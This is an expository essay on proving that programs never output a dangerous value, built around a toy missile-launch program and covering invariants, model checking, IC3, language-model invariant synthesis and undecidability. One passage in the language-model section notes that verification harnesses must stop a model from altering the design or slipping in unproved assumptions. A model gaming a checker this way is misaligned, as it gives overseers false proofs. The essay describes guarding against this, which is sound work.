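# Proving that a complicated program never outputs a dangerous value, and why such proofs are hard to obtain

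## What does it mean to prove that a program never outputs a dangerous value?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a computer program will or will not do. For example, it can establish whether a program could ever output a particular dangerous value. In testing, by contrast, programmers run the program on chosen inputs and look at the results.

Take a program P that reads sensor data and outputs one of two commands, WAIT or LAUNCH. LAUNCH fires a missile. Write x for an input and P(x) for the command that P outputs when it receives x. The property to prove is then:

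for every input x, P(x) ≠ LAUNCH

This form suits a program that takes one input, gives one answer and stops. A program that watches a radar runs as long as it has power, so the property has to refer to the program's states. A state is the values of all the program's variables at one moment. A step is a single indivisible action that takes the program from one state to the next. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, they repeat its last state forever.

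Suppose the watching program has three variables: the latest reading, a count of how many alarming readings have come in a row, and the current command. It starts with a count of zero and the command WAIT. At each step it takes a new reading and either adds one to the count or resets it to zero. A state is reachable if some series of readings brings the program into it. We can write down a state with a count of minus one, but no series of readings produces it. For such a program, the property is that no reachable state has LAUNCH as its command.

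Real requirements usually carry an exception, such as "never LAUNCH unless two officers have turned their keys". In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) observes that adding variables is enough to turn any "never" requirement into a condition on single states. Here the extra variable records whether both keys have turned, and the states to exclude are those where the command is LAUNCH and the variable is still "no".

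### One counterexample against every input

A single input on which P outputs LAUNCH is a counterexample that disproves the property, and anyone can confirm it by running the program once on that input. Proving the property requires covering every input. Even if a billion runs all end in WAIT, P could still output LAUNCH on an untested input.

Many inputs remain even if the program reads only two numbers, a and b, of 64 bits each, the size an ordinary processor handles in one operation. There are 2^128 possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take roughly 10^22 years, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. A million machines working in parallel would still need about 10^16 years. If the program runs continuously and reads a new pair every second, one minute of operation allows 2^7680 different input histories, a number with 2,312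 digits. Programs made of several processes running side by side can also take their steps in many different orders. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, gave this as the reason exhaustive testing of such programs is impossible.

Engineers in other fields can do without exhaustive tests because bridges and wings behave continuously. A slightly larger load bends a wing slightly more, so engineers can test at a few points, fill in the rest and add a margin. *When Formal Systems Kill* (Abramson and Pike, 2011) gives the example of a wing built to withstand one and a half times the pressure its designers expect. Nobody knows how to compute such a margin for software, where changing a single 1 to a 0 can reverse what the whole program does. A program may output WAIT when a is 1000 or 1002, but LAUNCH when a is 1001. Estimating the *probability* of LAUNCH from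 a long run of clean tests is a separate, statistical problem, but the tests are weak evidence that LAUNCH is impossible. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, wrote in *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985) that trying examples is like verifying a theorem by substituting numbers.

A proof covers inputs in groups instead of one at a time. Suppose a program computes a² + b², divides the result by 4, and outputs LAUNCH if the remainder is 3 and WAIT otherwise. The square of an even number leaves remainder 0 on division by 4. The square of an odd number leaves remainder 1, since (2k + 1)² = 4(k² + k) + 1. The sum of two squares therefore leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2, so the program never outputs LAUNCH. Each of a and b is either even or odd, so four cases cover all 3.4 × 10^38 pairs. Few programs are this easy to prove safe. If a program contains loops, the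 proof usually needs an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

### Specifications, proofs and verdicts

That proof has a gap, because it treats a² + b² as an ordinary whole number, and a 64-bit variable cannot hold the square of a large 64-bit number. What happens when the result is too large depends on the machine. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) lists several conventions for such overflow. Under one of them the result wraps round, so that the largest number plus one gives zero. The proof still holds in this case, because wrapping subtracts multiples of 2^64, which are also multiples of 4, so the remainder on division by 4 doesn't change. Under another convention the machine replaces any result that is too large with the largest number it can represent. With 64 bits that number is 2^64 − 1, which leaves remainder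 3. On such a machine the input a = 2^32, b = 0 launches the missile, and so does almost every other input.

So a proof establishes an exact statement, called the specification, about an exactly described machine. In the example, the specification is "for every pair of 64-bit numbers a and b, the output is not LAUNCH", which has no definite meaning until we define how the machine adds and multiplies. A proof is a chain of steps that ends in the specification, and each step follows by a stated rule from axioms or earlier steps. The four cases above form such a chain if the machine uses wrap-around arithmetic.

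Most proofs in mathematics journals are informal but rigorous enough to convince a sceptical expert. Lamport reserves the word "formal" for proofs detailed enough for a computer to check. Proof assistants are software for writing and checking formal proofs, and the best-known are Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. If the LAUNCH proof omitted the case in which a is odd and b is even, the proof assistant would report an unproved case and would not accept the theorem.

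People also build tools that search for proofs or dangers automatically. Such a tool is sound if it never calls a dangerous program safe, and complete if it always reaches a verdict and proves every safe program safe. Logicians use these words in nearly the same way for systems of rules. In *Semantics & Verification*, Tarlecki calls a logic for programs sound if it proves only true statements of correctness, and complete if it proves all the true ones. Either property is easy to achieve without the other. A tool that answers "may output LAUNCH" for every program is sound, and one that answers "safe" for every program is complete.

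Useful tools tend to give up some completeness, so they produce false alarms, which are warnings about a dangerous output that cannot occur. For example, a tool might track only the smallest and largest value each variable can take. For the program with the squares, it would calculate that the sum lies between 0 and 2^64 − 1. That range contains many numbers with remainder 3, so the tool would warn that LAUNCH is possible. The warning is false on the wrap-around machine, but the tool is still sound. A programmer can easily check a warning that includes specific values of a and b by running the program on them, but otherwise has to find some other way to tell whether the danger is real.

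### Safety and liveness

Hoare listed another convention for overflow, under which a calculation that overflows has no result and the program never finishes. On a machine that follows this convention, the program with the squares never outputs LAUNCH, but it also never outputs WAIT when a = 2^32.

Lamport brought two terms into the study of programs in 1977 that separate these matters. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. "The program never outputs LAUNCH" is a safety property, while "the program eventually answers every reading" is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider made the distinction exact. On their account the bad thing that a safety property forbids must happen at an identifiable point in the run, and nothing that comes later can make up for it. In symbols, with σ for a run, σᵢ for its first i states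 and β for any continuation, P is a safety property if

σ ∉ P implies that there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

LAUNCH fits the definition well, since no later command can recall the missile. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies it. "The program eventually answers" is an example, because a program that has been silent for any length of time may still answer. A finite record can therefore refute a safety property but never a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of single runs is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "The program outputs WAIT until an operator switches it off, and an operator eventually does" combines the safety property that the program doesn't stop outputting WAIT before it is switched off with the liveness property that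 an operator eventually switches it off.

Safety and liveness properties require different proofs. To prove a safety property, one shows that some condition holds throughout every run. To prove a liveness property, one typically finds a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever. Some requirements, such as "an operator can always abort", are neither. That requirement concerns what could happen next rather than what does happen, so one cannot tell from any single run whether it holds.

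A program that never outputs anything satisfies "never LAUNCH" but is useless, so anyone who receives a proof of that property should ask what else the program has to do. Computer Things' *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020) goes slightly too far in saying that a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties, because it also counts deadlines as safety properties. A program that outputs nothing violates "Answer each reading within 100 milliseconds" at an identifiable moment, when the time for a reading runs out.

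### Turing, Floyd and Hoare

The idea of proving programs correct is nearly as old as the stored-program computer. On 24 June 1949, according to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*, Alan Turing gave a talk called "Checking a large routine" at the inaugural conference of EDSAC, an early computer in Cambridge. He began with a sum of five four-digit numbers. Someone who sees only the numbers and the total, 26104, has to check the whole addition at once, because of the carries. If the total of each column is also written down, the checker can check each column separately. Turing wanted programmers to help in the same way by writing down assertions about the states the machine can reach. The checker could then verify each assertion separately, in any order.

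His example computed the factorial n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) by repeated addition. He supplied assertions about the contents of five storage locations and, to show that the routine stops, a quantity that decreases at every step. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, reproduces much of the text, including a remark relevant to the trouble with the squares. Turing wrote that the result is right provided it is less than 2^40, but he had ignored this condition. Since 15! exceeds 2^40, the claim holds only up to n = 14. The talk made little impression. Wiedijk (2016), in *A large routine*, reports that the physicist Douglas Hartree objected to Turing's use of the word "induction".

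Robert Floyd worked out a general method in 1967, attaching a formula to each arrow of a program's flowchart. Two years later Tony Hoare, then in Belfast, moved the formulas into the text of the program. In his notation the LAUNCH property reads

true { P } command ≠ LAUNCH

which means that, whatever holds beforehand, the command is not LAUNCH if and when P finishes. The formula leaves open whether P finishes at all. Hoare's version became the standard one, by Lamport's account, because a proof about a statement breaks up into independent proofs about its parts. Hoare himself made a practical case for the work. More than half the time spent on a programming project often went on testing, and among the possible costs of an error he listed a crashed aeroplane and a world war.

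### The dispute over missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, needed software that could detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at the warheads, with almost no time for people to intervene. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, sat on the panel advising on its computing. He resigned in June 1985 and published his reasons in eight short essays.

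Parnas (1985) argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that missile-defence software would be untrustworthy because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before it was needed. Its designers would have to make assumptions about enemy weapons, and the enemy could change those weapons on the day of battle. Nobody could predict which computers and communication links would still be working. Military software ordinarily becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and Parnas recalled seeing debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. A war fought by missile defences would be over before anyone could make such repairs. Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* that Parnas told a Congressional committee that December that the software would be open to catastrophic failure.

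In one of the essays, Parnas considered whether proof could replace the missing tests, and thought it could not. The proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines that performed neat mathematical tasks. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) reports estimates of at least ten million lines for the missile defence software. Parnas added that long proofs read only by their author are unreliable. In twenty years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it rested on extremely unrealistic assumptions. His deepest objection was that no specification existed, and that even if someone wrote one, there would be no way to prove that a program satisfying it would do what people expected. Other computer scientists replied that millions of instructions do not by themselves make a program impossible to write or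 verify. The system was never built, so the disagreement was never tested in practice.

Parnas's figure of 500 lines applied to the techniques of his day. The objection about specifications applies whatever the technique, but it is less serious for the LAUNCH property than for missile defence. Nobody could describe exactly what the defence software had to do, whereas "never output LAUNCH" takes one line. The property becomes hard to specify again if it includes the exception a military user would want, "unless the country is under attack". Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at Xerox, observed in the same year that designers can specify what a program does to the voltage on a wire, but people care that it launches only if the attack is real. The program has variables for radar echoes but none for whether an attack is real, and in 1960 an American warning station mistook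 echoes from the rising moon for Soviet missiles.

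## How is such a proof constructed?

Most proofs of safety properties rely on an inductive invariant, a condition that is true when the program starts, stays true after every step, and rules out the dangerous output. Finding such a condition proves that the program never produces that output, however long it runs.

A program with two variables can show the method. The variables, x and y, are whole numbers that start at 1. At each step the program replaces x with x + 1 and y with y + x, using the old value of x both times. It outputs LAUNCH if y ever falls below 1. Bradley uses this program, without the LAUNCH output, in *Understanding IC3* to explain the thinking behind a proof-search algorithm. The values of (x, y) begin (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 4), (4, 7), (5, 11), and y plainly never goes down.

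### A condition that is true but not inductive

The obvious first attempt, proving "y is at least 1" by induction, fails. The condition holds at the start, where y = 1, but we must also show that if y ≥ 1 in some state, then y ≥ 1 one step later. The state x = −5, y = 1 is a counterexample, because the next value of y is −4.

No run reaches that state, because x starts at 1 and only grows. But the induction may use only what we have assumed, and "y ≥ 1" does not restrict x. A state like (−5, 1), which satisfies the condition but leads in one step to a state that violates it, is called a counterexample to induction. It does not show that the program is dangerous. Su, Bu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CIll* that if the property is true, every counterexample to induction must be unreachable, since otherwise the program could reach it and violate the property one step later.

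Adding "x is at least 0" completes the proof. The new condition I is "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1", and it has to pass three checks:

- At the start x = 1 and y = 1, so I holds.
- If x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1, then x + 1 ≥ 0 and y + x ≥ 1, so a step preserves I.
- If I holds, then y ≥ 1, so the output is not LAUNCH.

In symbols, with Init for the starting condition, T for the step, P for the safety property and a prime for the next state:

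Init ⇒ I,  I ∧ T ⇒ I′,  I ⇒ P

The invariant only has to contain every reachable state, exclude every dangerous one, and have no step leading out of it. It doesn't have to describe the reachable states exactly, and this one doesn't: it includes (7, 1), for example, although y is 22 whenever x is 7. Several conditions would work here, including "x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1" and the exact description, "x ≥ 1 and y = 1 + x(x − 1)/2".

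The three checks are routine, but a person or a tool has to invent the condition on x. This is the creative step in the proof, because the property mentions only y and gives no hint of such a condition. *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions* (Ding, Bai and colleagues, 2026) notes that a suitable strengthening always exists for a true property, but that it isn't guaranteed to be small or easy to find.

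In this program, we can prove x ≥ 0 first and then use it to prove y ≥ 1. Bradley gives a second program in which that is impossible. It also starts at (1, 1), but each step replaces both x and y with their sum. Now x ≥ 0 is not inductive by itself, because y might be negative, and neither is y ≥ 1, because x might be negative. The two conditions pass the checks only when they are combined. In a large program, many conditions can depend on one another in this way, and leaving out one makes the proofs of the others fail.

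### Checking several steps at a time

We can try to avoid the invention by assuming more history. In k-induction, we assume that y ≥ 1 in k consecutive states and try to prove it for the next one. We check the first k states of the real run separately. The extra history removes some impossible chains. With k = 2, for example, a chain that starts at (−5, 1) is no longer an obstacle, because its second state violates y ≥ 1.

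Longer chains take its place, however. Starting from (−4, 10), the program goes through

(−4, 10) → (−3, 6) → (−2, 3) → (−1, 1) → (0, 0)

with four safe states and then LAUNCH. The same construction works for every k. Start from x = −(k + 1) and y = 1 + k(k + 3)/2. Over the next k steps y falls by k + 1, then by k, and so on down to 2, which brings it to exactly 1. The following step subtracts 1 more and leaves 0. Whatever k we choose, there is a chain of safe but unreachable states long enough to defeat it.

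In a program with finitely many states, a chain of states can go on forever only by repeating some of them. Ding and colleagues use the term "spurious loop" for a cycle of unreachable states that all satisfy the property, with an exit to a state that doesn't. A path can go round the cycle any number of times before leaving, so increasing k never rules out such paths. The proof then needs either another invariant or a requirement that no state on the path repeats. With that requirement, some k is always large enough if the property is true, though Bradley warns that this k can be prohibitively large.

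### The same program in 32-bit arithmetic

The proof above treats x and y as whole numbers of any size. Suppose that the program runs on a machine with 32-bit signed variables, which hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, and that results outside this range wrap around. After n steps,

y = 1 + n(n + 1)/2.

At n = 65,535 this gives 2,147,450,881, which still fits, but at n = 65,536 it gives 2,147,516,417, which is too large. The machine subtracts 2^32 and stores −2,147,450,879, and the program outputs LAUNCH. At one step per second this takes just over 18 hours, so a test lasting a full working day would end before it happened.

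The proof was valid for whole numbers but not for this machine, because the step from "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1" to "y + x ≥ 1" can fail in wrap-around arithmetic. On a machine that replaces every result that is too large with the largest value it can represent, y would stay at that value and the program would be safe. The program with the squares was safe with wrap-around arithmetic but would be unsafe on a machine that caps results in this way.

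A programmer could repair the program by letting it take a step only while x is below 65,536. The old invariant is too weak to prove the repaired program safe, because it allows x = 1, y = 2,147,483,647, and one step from there overflows. The proof now needs a condition that relates y to x. The condition 1 ≤ x ≤ 65,536 and 1 ≤ y ≤ 1 + x(x − 1)/2 passes all three checks and keeps y at or below 2,147,450,881. Accounting for the real machine has made the invariant harder to find, even though the repaired program is simpler in that it eventually stops changing.

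### Hoare logic and SMT solvers

Hoare logic gives rules for turning a program's text into statements to check. The rule for an assignment x := f works backwards from the condition we want afterwards. That condition will hold if the same condition, with f in place of x, holds beforehand. The step in the example is y := y + x followed by x := x + 1, and we want x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1 at the end. Before the second assignment, we need x + 1 ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1. Before the first, we need x + 1 ≥ 0 and y + x ≥ 1. We must still show that the invariant implies this last condition, which is the second check from the list above.

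These substitutions need no ingenuity, but proofs about loops do. Hoare's rule for "while B do S" requires a condition, called an invariant, that S preserves whenever B is true. The rule lets us conclude that the invariant still holds when the loop ends, with B now false, but it doesn't provide a way to find the invariant. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, taking y from a remainder r and adding 1 to a quotient q on each pass. The invariant is x = r + y × q. The formal proof takes twelve lines, and Hoare admitted that it was tedious.

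In 1969 a person had to supply the invariant and check it. Programming languages built for verification, such as Dafny, now automate the checking. The programmer writes an invariant beside each loop (King and Koutavas, 2026, *Learning from Mutants*). Dafny turns the checks into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an SMT solver.

An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") searches for values that make a formula true. It extends the older SAT solvers, which handle only variables that are true or false, to formulas containing arithmetic and other structures. To prove that a step preserves a condition, a tool asks for a violation. For the first attempt on the example program the formula is

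y ≥ 1,  x′ = x + 1,  y′ = y + x,  y′ < 1.

Erkok, in *Documentation.SBV.Examples.ProofTools.Strengthen*, runs the example through a library that passes such formulas to a solver. The solver finds a counterexample to induction, the step from (−1, 1) to (0, 0). With x ≥ 0 added to the formula, no solution exists, because x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1 imply y′ = y + x ≥ 1, which contradicts y′ < 1. The library then prints "Q.E.D."

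The solver's answer depends on the arithmetic in the formula. If the tool describes x and y as 32-bit values that wrap around, the formula has solutions again. One is x = 65,536, y = 2,147,450,881, the last state before the real program launches. A solver can also fail to answer. Formulas that multiply unknown whole numbers are especially hard, and no procedure can settle all of them, so the solver may stop without an answer or run until someone stops it.

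When Dafny rejects an invariant, it reports whether the check failed on entering the loop, after a pass through the loop, or in the code that follows. The programmer still has to work out whether the program is dangerous or the invariant is merely too weak, then change one or the other and try again.

### Abstract interpretation

In 1973 Radhia Cousot heard the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra prove programs correct by inventing invariants, and she had the idea of calculating them instead. *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2024) describes how she and Patrick Cousot developed this idea into abstract interpretation. The analyser runs the program on descriptions that each cover many states. The simplest version describes each variable by an interval, as did the tool that raised a false alarm about the squares.

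For the example program, the analysis starts with x and y both in [1, 1]. After at most one step, both lie in [1, 2]. After at most two, x lies in [1, 3] and y in [1, 4]. The upper bounds would rise forever, so the analyser applies what the Cousots called widening. If a bound keeps moving, the analyser replaces it with infinity. Now x and y both lie in [1, ∞). One more step puts them in [2, ∞), which is inside [1, ∞), so the calculation can stop. The analyser has automatically found the invariant "x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1".

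Widening guarantees that the analysis stops. When the Cousots presented the work at a conference in 1976, a member of the audience began looking for a program on which the analysis would run forever. The session chair, Peter Naur, stopped him because there was a proof that no such program exists.

This method loses precision. In Cousot's example, a loop counts i up from 1 while i is less than a constant m. Widening gives i an upper bound of the largest number the machine can hold, so after the loop the analyser can establish only that i is at least m. A further pass that uses the test i < m recovers the exact value, i = m. Other losses are permanent. For example, a program might have two counters, c and d, that both start at 0 and rise by 1 at every step, and output LAUNCH if they ever differ. Interval analysis gives each counter the range [0, ∞). Those ranges include c = 3, d = 7, so the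 analyser raises a false alarm that LAUNCH is possible. Each interval is correct, but the program is safe because c always equals d, and separate intervals cannot express that relation.

The analyser can avoid this alarm by using a more detailed description of the variables. In *A New Numerical Abstract Domain Based on Difference-Bound Matrices*, Miné has it keep an upper limit on the difference between every pair of variables, as well as on each variable alone. At the start, c − d ≤ 0 and d − c ≤ 0. Adding 1 to both counters changes neither difference, so both limits hold after every step, and together they imply c = d.

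More precise descriptions require more memory and computation. For intervals, both grow in proportion to the number of variables, n. Miné's differences need a table of n² entries and calculations that take on the order of n³ operations, so a thousand variables require a million entries and about a billion operations each time the analyser tightens the bounds in the table. Polyhedra, which can express any linear inequality among the variables, are more precise still, but the memory they need grows exponentially with n.

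In abstract interpretation, the designer of the analyser chooses what kinds of condition it can express, and the analyser calculates an invariant of those kinds. If the proof needs a different kind, the analyser raises a false alarm. Computability theory shows that no choice of kinds avoids false alarms for every program. On the 32-bit version of the example, an interval analyser would also raise an alarm, but that alarm would be justified because y + x may exceed the maximum.

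### Model checking

A model checker explores the states of a program systematically. The simplest kind keeps a list of the states it has found, adds every state reachable from them in one step, and stops when nothing new appears. If the list contains no dangerous state, it is an inductive invariant, since it includes the start and no step leads out of it. If a dangerous state turns up, the path to it is a counterexample. The checker finds the launch in the 32-bit program after 65,536 steps, a trivial amount of work. It never finishes on the whole-number version, because there is always another state.

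The number of states can double with every added bit of memory, so for larger designs engineers describe sets of states with formulas instead of lists. In bounded model checking, the tool writes out d copies of the step one after another and uses a solver to check whether any sequence of inputs leads from the start to a dangerous state within d steps. Ding and colleagues distinguish three outcomes of such work on computer chips: the property is proven for all time, a run refutes it, or the tool reports only that no violation exists within d steps. Bounded model checking by itself can never prove the property for all time. For the example program, it would report no violation at a depth of 1,000 or even 65,535, which is easy to mistake for a proof.

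### IC3

Bradley designed IC3, also called property-directed reachability, to find the invariant in small pieces. It keeps a series of conditions called frames, F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. F₀ describes the starting states. Each later frame Fᵢ must hold in every state the program can reach within i steps, but it may also hold in other states.

On the example program, the search could go as follows. F₀ is "x = 1 and y = 1", and F₁ begins as the property itself, "y ≥ 1". The solver looks for a state allowed by F₁ that leads to LAUNCH in one step, and returns (−1, 1). IC3 then checks that the program cannot reach this state within one step. This holds because one step from (1, 1) leads only to (2, 2). If IC3 excluded only (−1, 1), the solver would next return (−2, 1), then (−3, 1), without end. IC3 therefore generalises by looking for a simple condition, such as "x ≥ 0", that excludes the bad state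 along with many similar ones and still passes the checks. Once F₁ contains this condition, no state in F₁ leads to LAUNCH.

IC3 then adds a new frame, F₂, and tests which conditions it can carry forward. A step from F₁ always leaves x ≥ 0, so IC3 adds that condition to F₂. F₁ and F₂ are now identical, so a step from F₁ never leads outside F₁. F₁ is therefore an inductive invariant, and the proof is complete. If the backward search had reached a starting state, the path would have been a counterexample.

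Software can do even the generalisation. An earlier method by Bradley searches for numbers a, b and c such that ax + by + c ≥ 0 is true at the start, stays true after every step, and is false at the bad state (−1, 1). One solution is a = 1, b = 0, c = 0, which gives the condition x ≥ 0. When IC3 is used on chips, it works with individual bits, and its conditions have the form "this bit is 0 or that bit is 1". It generalises such a condition by dropping parts of it as long as the checks still succeed. A typical proof takes thousands to millions of small solver queries, whereas bounded model checking uses a few enormous ones.

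IC3 fails by running out of time. Its pieces may hold for the first few steps and then break down, so that no two frames ever agree. Or the invariant may be simple for a person to state but impractically long when written in terms of bits. Su and colleagues give the example of a small circuit that adds three numbers a, b and c in two different orders, storing a + b and c in one pair of registers and a + c and b in another. The property to prove is that the two totals agree, and the invariant is that the first pair has the same sum as the second. Written as conditions on single bits, without auxiliary variables, this invariant needs a number of conditions that grows exponentially with the width of the registers. They also report that 46 problems at the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition went unsolved by every tool that entered.

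### Interactive proof

With a proof assistant, a person chooses the invariant and also directs the proof. In the example, the user defines the step, states the theorem "after n steps, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1", and tells the assistant to use induction on n. The assistant then displays two goals, the case n = 0 and going from n to n + 1, and the user proves each with a command that does the arithmetic. If the user had stated only y ≥ 1, no command could prove the remaining goal, "y + x ≥ 1", because nothing would be known about x.

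The advantage of this approach is that the invariant can be anything mathematics can express, including conditions on infinitely many objects. One could prove the formula y = 1 + n(n + 1)/2 itself, then derive the exact step at which a 32-bit version overflows. The disadvantages are that the proof takes a lot of work and that failure is hard to interpret. An unfinished goal may mean that the property is false, that the invariant is too weak, or that the user hasn't yet thought of the right argument.

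*Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* recommends testing a property on many random inputs before attempting a proof, because people can waste a lot of time trying to prove something false. If a test fails, either the program or the statement of the property needs correcting. Such tests would have caught many mistakes in the 32-bit example, but they would have caught the overflow only if they ran for at least 65,536 steps.

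Some tools divide the work between a person and the machine. Ivy, which is mainly for programs in which several computers coordinate by exchanging messages, finds counterexamples to induction, and a person generalises them into a candidate invariant. Ivy then searches for a short run that violates the candidate and, if it finds none, checks whether the candidate is inductive.

### Invariants proposed by language models

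By 2026 researchers were using language models to propose invariants, which a conventional tool would usually then verify. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) calls this arrangement guess-and-check. A wrong guess wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because every invariant must pass the same three checks, whoever proposed it. The tool must also stop the model from altering the design or adding an assumption such as "assume x ≥ 0" without proving it, since either could make almost anything pass. Su and colleagues count any run in which the model does either as a failure, and Ding and colleagues check the final invariants against a fresh copy of the design.

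Language models are useful here because they can infer what a program's variables are for from its source code. Fan, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-IC3*, describe a chip design with two copies of a controller that must always finish at the same moment. An ordinary IC3 tool generalised from one bad state to "the first copy is not yet done", which holds after one step but fails later. Given the source code, the language model proposed that the two copies are always in the same state, which holds at every step and explains why they finish together. Their system solved 10 of 14 test problems within an hour each, including four that none of the three comparison tools solved. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) describes IC3Syn, a method that also builds on IC3, for programs that run across several computers.

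Ding and colleagues tested their system on a larger scale, with 587 properties of chip designs. They gave the model a tool that searches for spurious loops, to help it identify the missing invariant. They also let it add bookkeeping variables to record facts that no single part of the chip stores, such as the order in which packets arrived. The system proved 80.5% of the properties on average across 13 families of designs, compared with 36.4% for the strongest alternative. For the properties of commercial designs, half the finished proofs took at most 7.3 minutes to check. Without the added invariants, the same checking tool had failed to settle those properties in 12 hours. Finding such invariants can take experienced engineers months.

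Small models can learn part of the skill. King and Koutavas took correct loop invariants, damaged them so that Dafny rejected them, and trained models to repair them using Dafny's error messages. After training on these repairs and on examples where it had to supply a missing invariant, one small model could verify 50.8% of 472 test programs, up from 8.1%.

Su and colleagues used a language model on 76 sets of properties, from three small processors, that conventional tools had each failed to prove in five hours. It succeeded on all 43 sets from two of the processors, with simpler operations in place of multiplication and division. It proved none of the 33 from the third, which handles its operands one bit at a time and can take many steps to complete a single instruction. On that processor, a wrong guess may hold for nearly 100 steps before it fails, which is further than the quick bounded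 checks usually reach, so the model often had no counterexample to correct it with.

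## Why is there no method that works for every program?

Every technique described so far fails on some safe programs. Interval analysis raises false alarms, IC3 runs out of time, and people working with proof assistants get stuck. Better tools will fail on fewer programs, but no tool can succeed on all of them. This follows from a theorem that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936: no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

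### The halting problem

Computer scientists call the question of whether a given program stops on a given input the halting problem. Suppose we had a perfect checker for the LAUNCH property. We give it the text of any program, and it always answers, correctly, whether some input makes that program output LAUNCH. We could then solve the halting problem as well. Take any program P and any input w, and write a new program Q that does the following:

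1. Ignore the input that Q receives.
2. Run P on w and discard anything P outputs.
3. Output LAUNCH.

Q reaches the third line and launches exactly when P halts on w, so we can use the checker's result on whether Q is dangerous to determine whether P halts on w. We don't have to run Q, and writing it takes only a few lines around the text of P.

No algorithm solves the halting problem. To see why, suppose one did, and call it H. Given the text of a program M and an input x, H outputs "yes" if M halts on x and "no" if it doesn't. Now write a program G that takes the text y of a program and runs H to check whether y halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs "no", G stops, and if H outputs "yes", G loops forever. When G is run on its own text, it therefore loops forever if H outputs that it halts, and stops if H outputs that it doesn't. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist,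 and neither can the perfect checker. *Mechanizing Undecidable Properties of Rewriting Systems using the Rocq Prover* (Dudenhefner, 2026) formalises the theorem in Rocq for a very simple machine with one tape and two symbols.

An algorithm can still do half of the checker's job by eventually detecting every dangerous program. It runs the suspect program for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. If some input makes the program output LAUNCH, the search will eventually find that input. If no input does, the search runs forever without showing that the program is safe.

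There is also no general formula for how long to wait before concluding that a program will never halt. If a formula gave, for each program size, a number of steps within which every program that ever halts has done so, we could solve the halting problem by running a program for that many steps. The true limit must therefore grow faster than any function a computer can calculate. Researchers study this growth with Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write one symbol at a time on an unlimited tape. They measure a machine's size by its number of "states", which here means the rows in its table of rules. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) proves that a five-state machine with two symbols, started on a blank tape, either stops within 47,176,870 steps or never stops. BusyBeaverWiki, a reference site on small Turing machines, lists a six-state machine that stops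 only after more than 10^10^10^… steps, a tower of tens so tall that writing down its height takes another such tower.

### Rice's theorem

In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same difficulty affects almost every question about what programs compute. A program computes a partial function, which assigns an output to each input on which the program stops and nothing to the other inputs. A property of such functions is non-trivial if some programs compute functions that have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its function has a given non-trivial property. "Never outputs LAUNCH" is non-trivial, because a program that always outputs WAIT has this property and one that always outputs LAUNCH does not.

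The proof generalises the construction of Q to any non-trivial property. We can assume that a program that never stops lacks the property, because otherwise we can use the opposite property instead. Let R be a program that has the property. Q now runs P on w and, if that finishes, runs R on Q's input. If P halts on w, Q computes the same function as R and so has the property; otherwise Q runs forever and lacks it. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

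The theorem rules out a single algorithm that takes any program as input, always answers and is never wrong, so no tool is both sound and complete for all programs. But the theorem doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to analyze. For any one program, either an algorithm that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "dangerous" is correct, although we may not know which. The theorem also doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word LAUNCH, or about how the program behaves during its first thousand steps on a given input.

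Compilers routinely guarantee that a function returns an integer, which is consistent with Rice's theorem. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* explains that this guarantee is trivial in Rice's sense, because every program either runs forever or leaves behind some bits that can be read as an integer. A compiler can also enforce something more informative, such as that a function returns only WAIT or ALARM, but it does so by rejecting every text that breaks its rules, including some safe programs. For example, it would reject a program that outputs LAUNCH only if 1 = 2.

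### Safe programs that have no proof

A second limit concerns individual programs. Mathematicians usually work from ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), a set of axioms from which nearly all ordinary mathematics follows. A computer can generate every proof from these axioms one by one. Let Z be a program that does this and outputs LAUNCH if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. Such a proof would mean that ZFC is inconsistent, or contradicts itself. Almost all mathematicians believe that ZFC is consistent, in which case Z runs forever and never outputs LAUNCH.

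If ZFC is consistent, Z is safe, but ZFC cannot prove it. A proof that Z never launches would amount to a proof that ZFC is consistent, and Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

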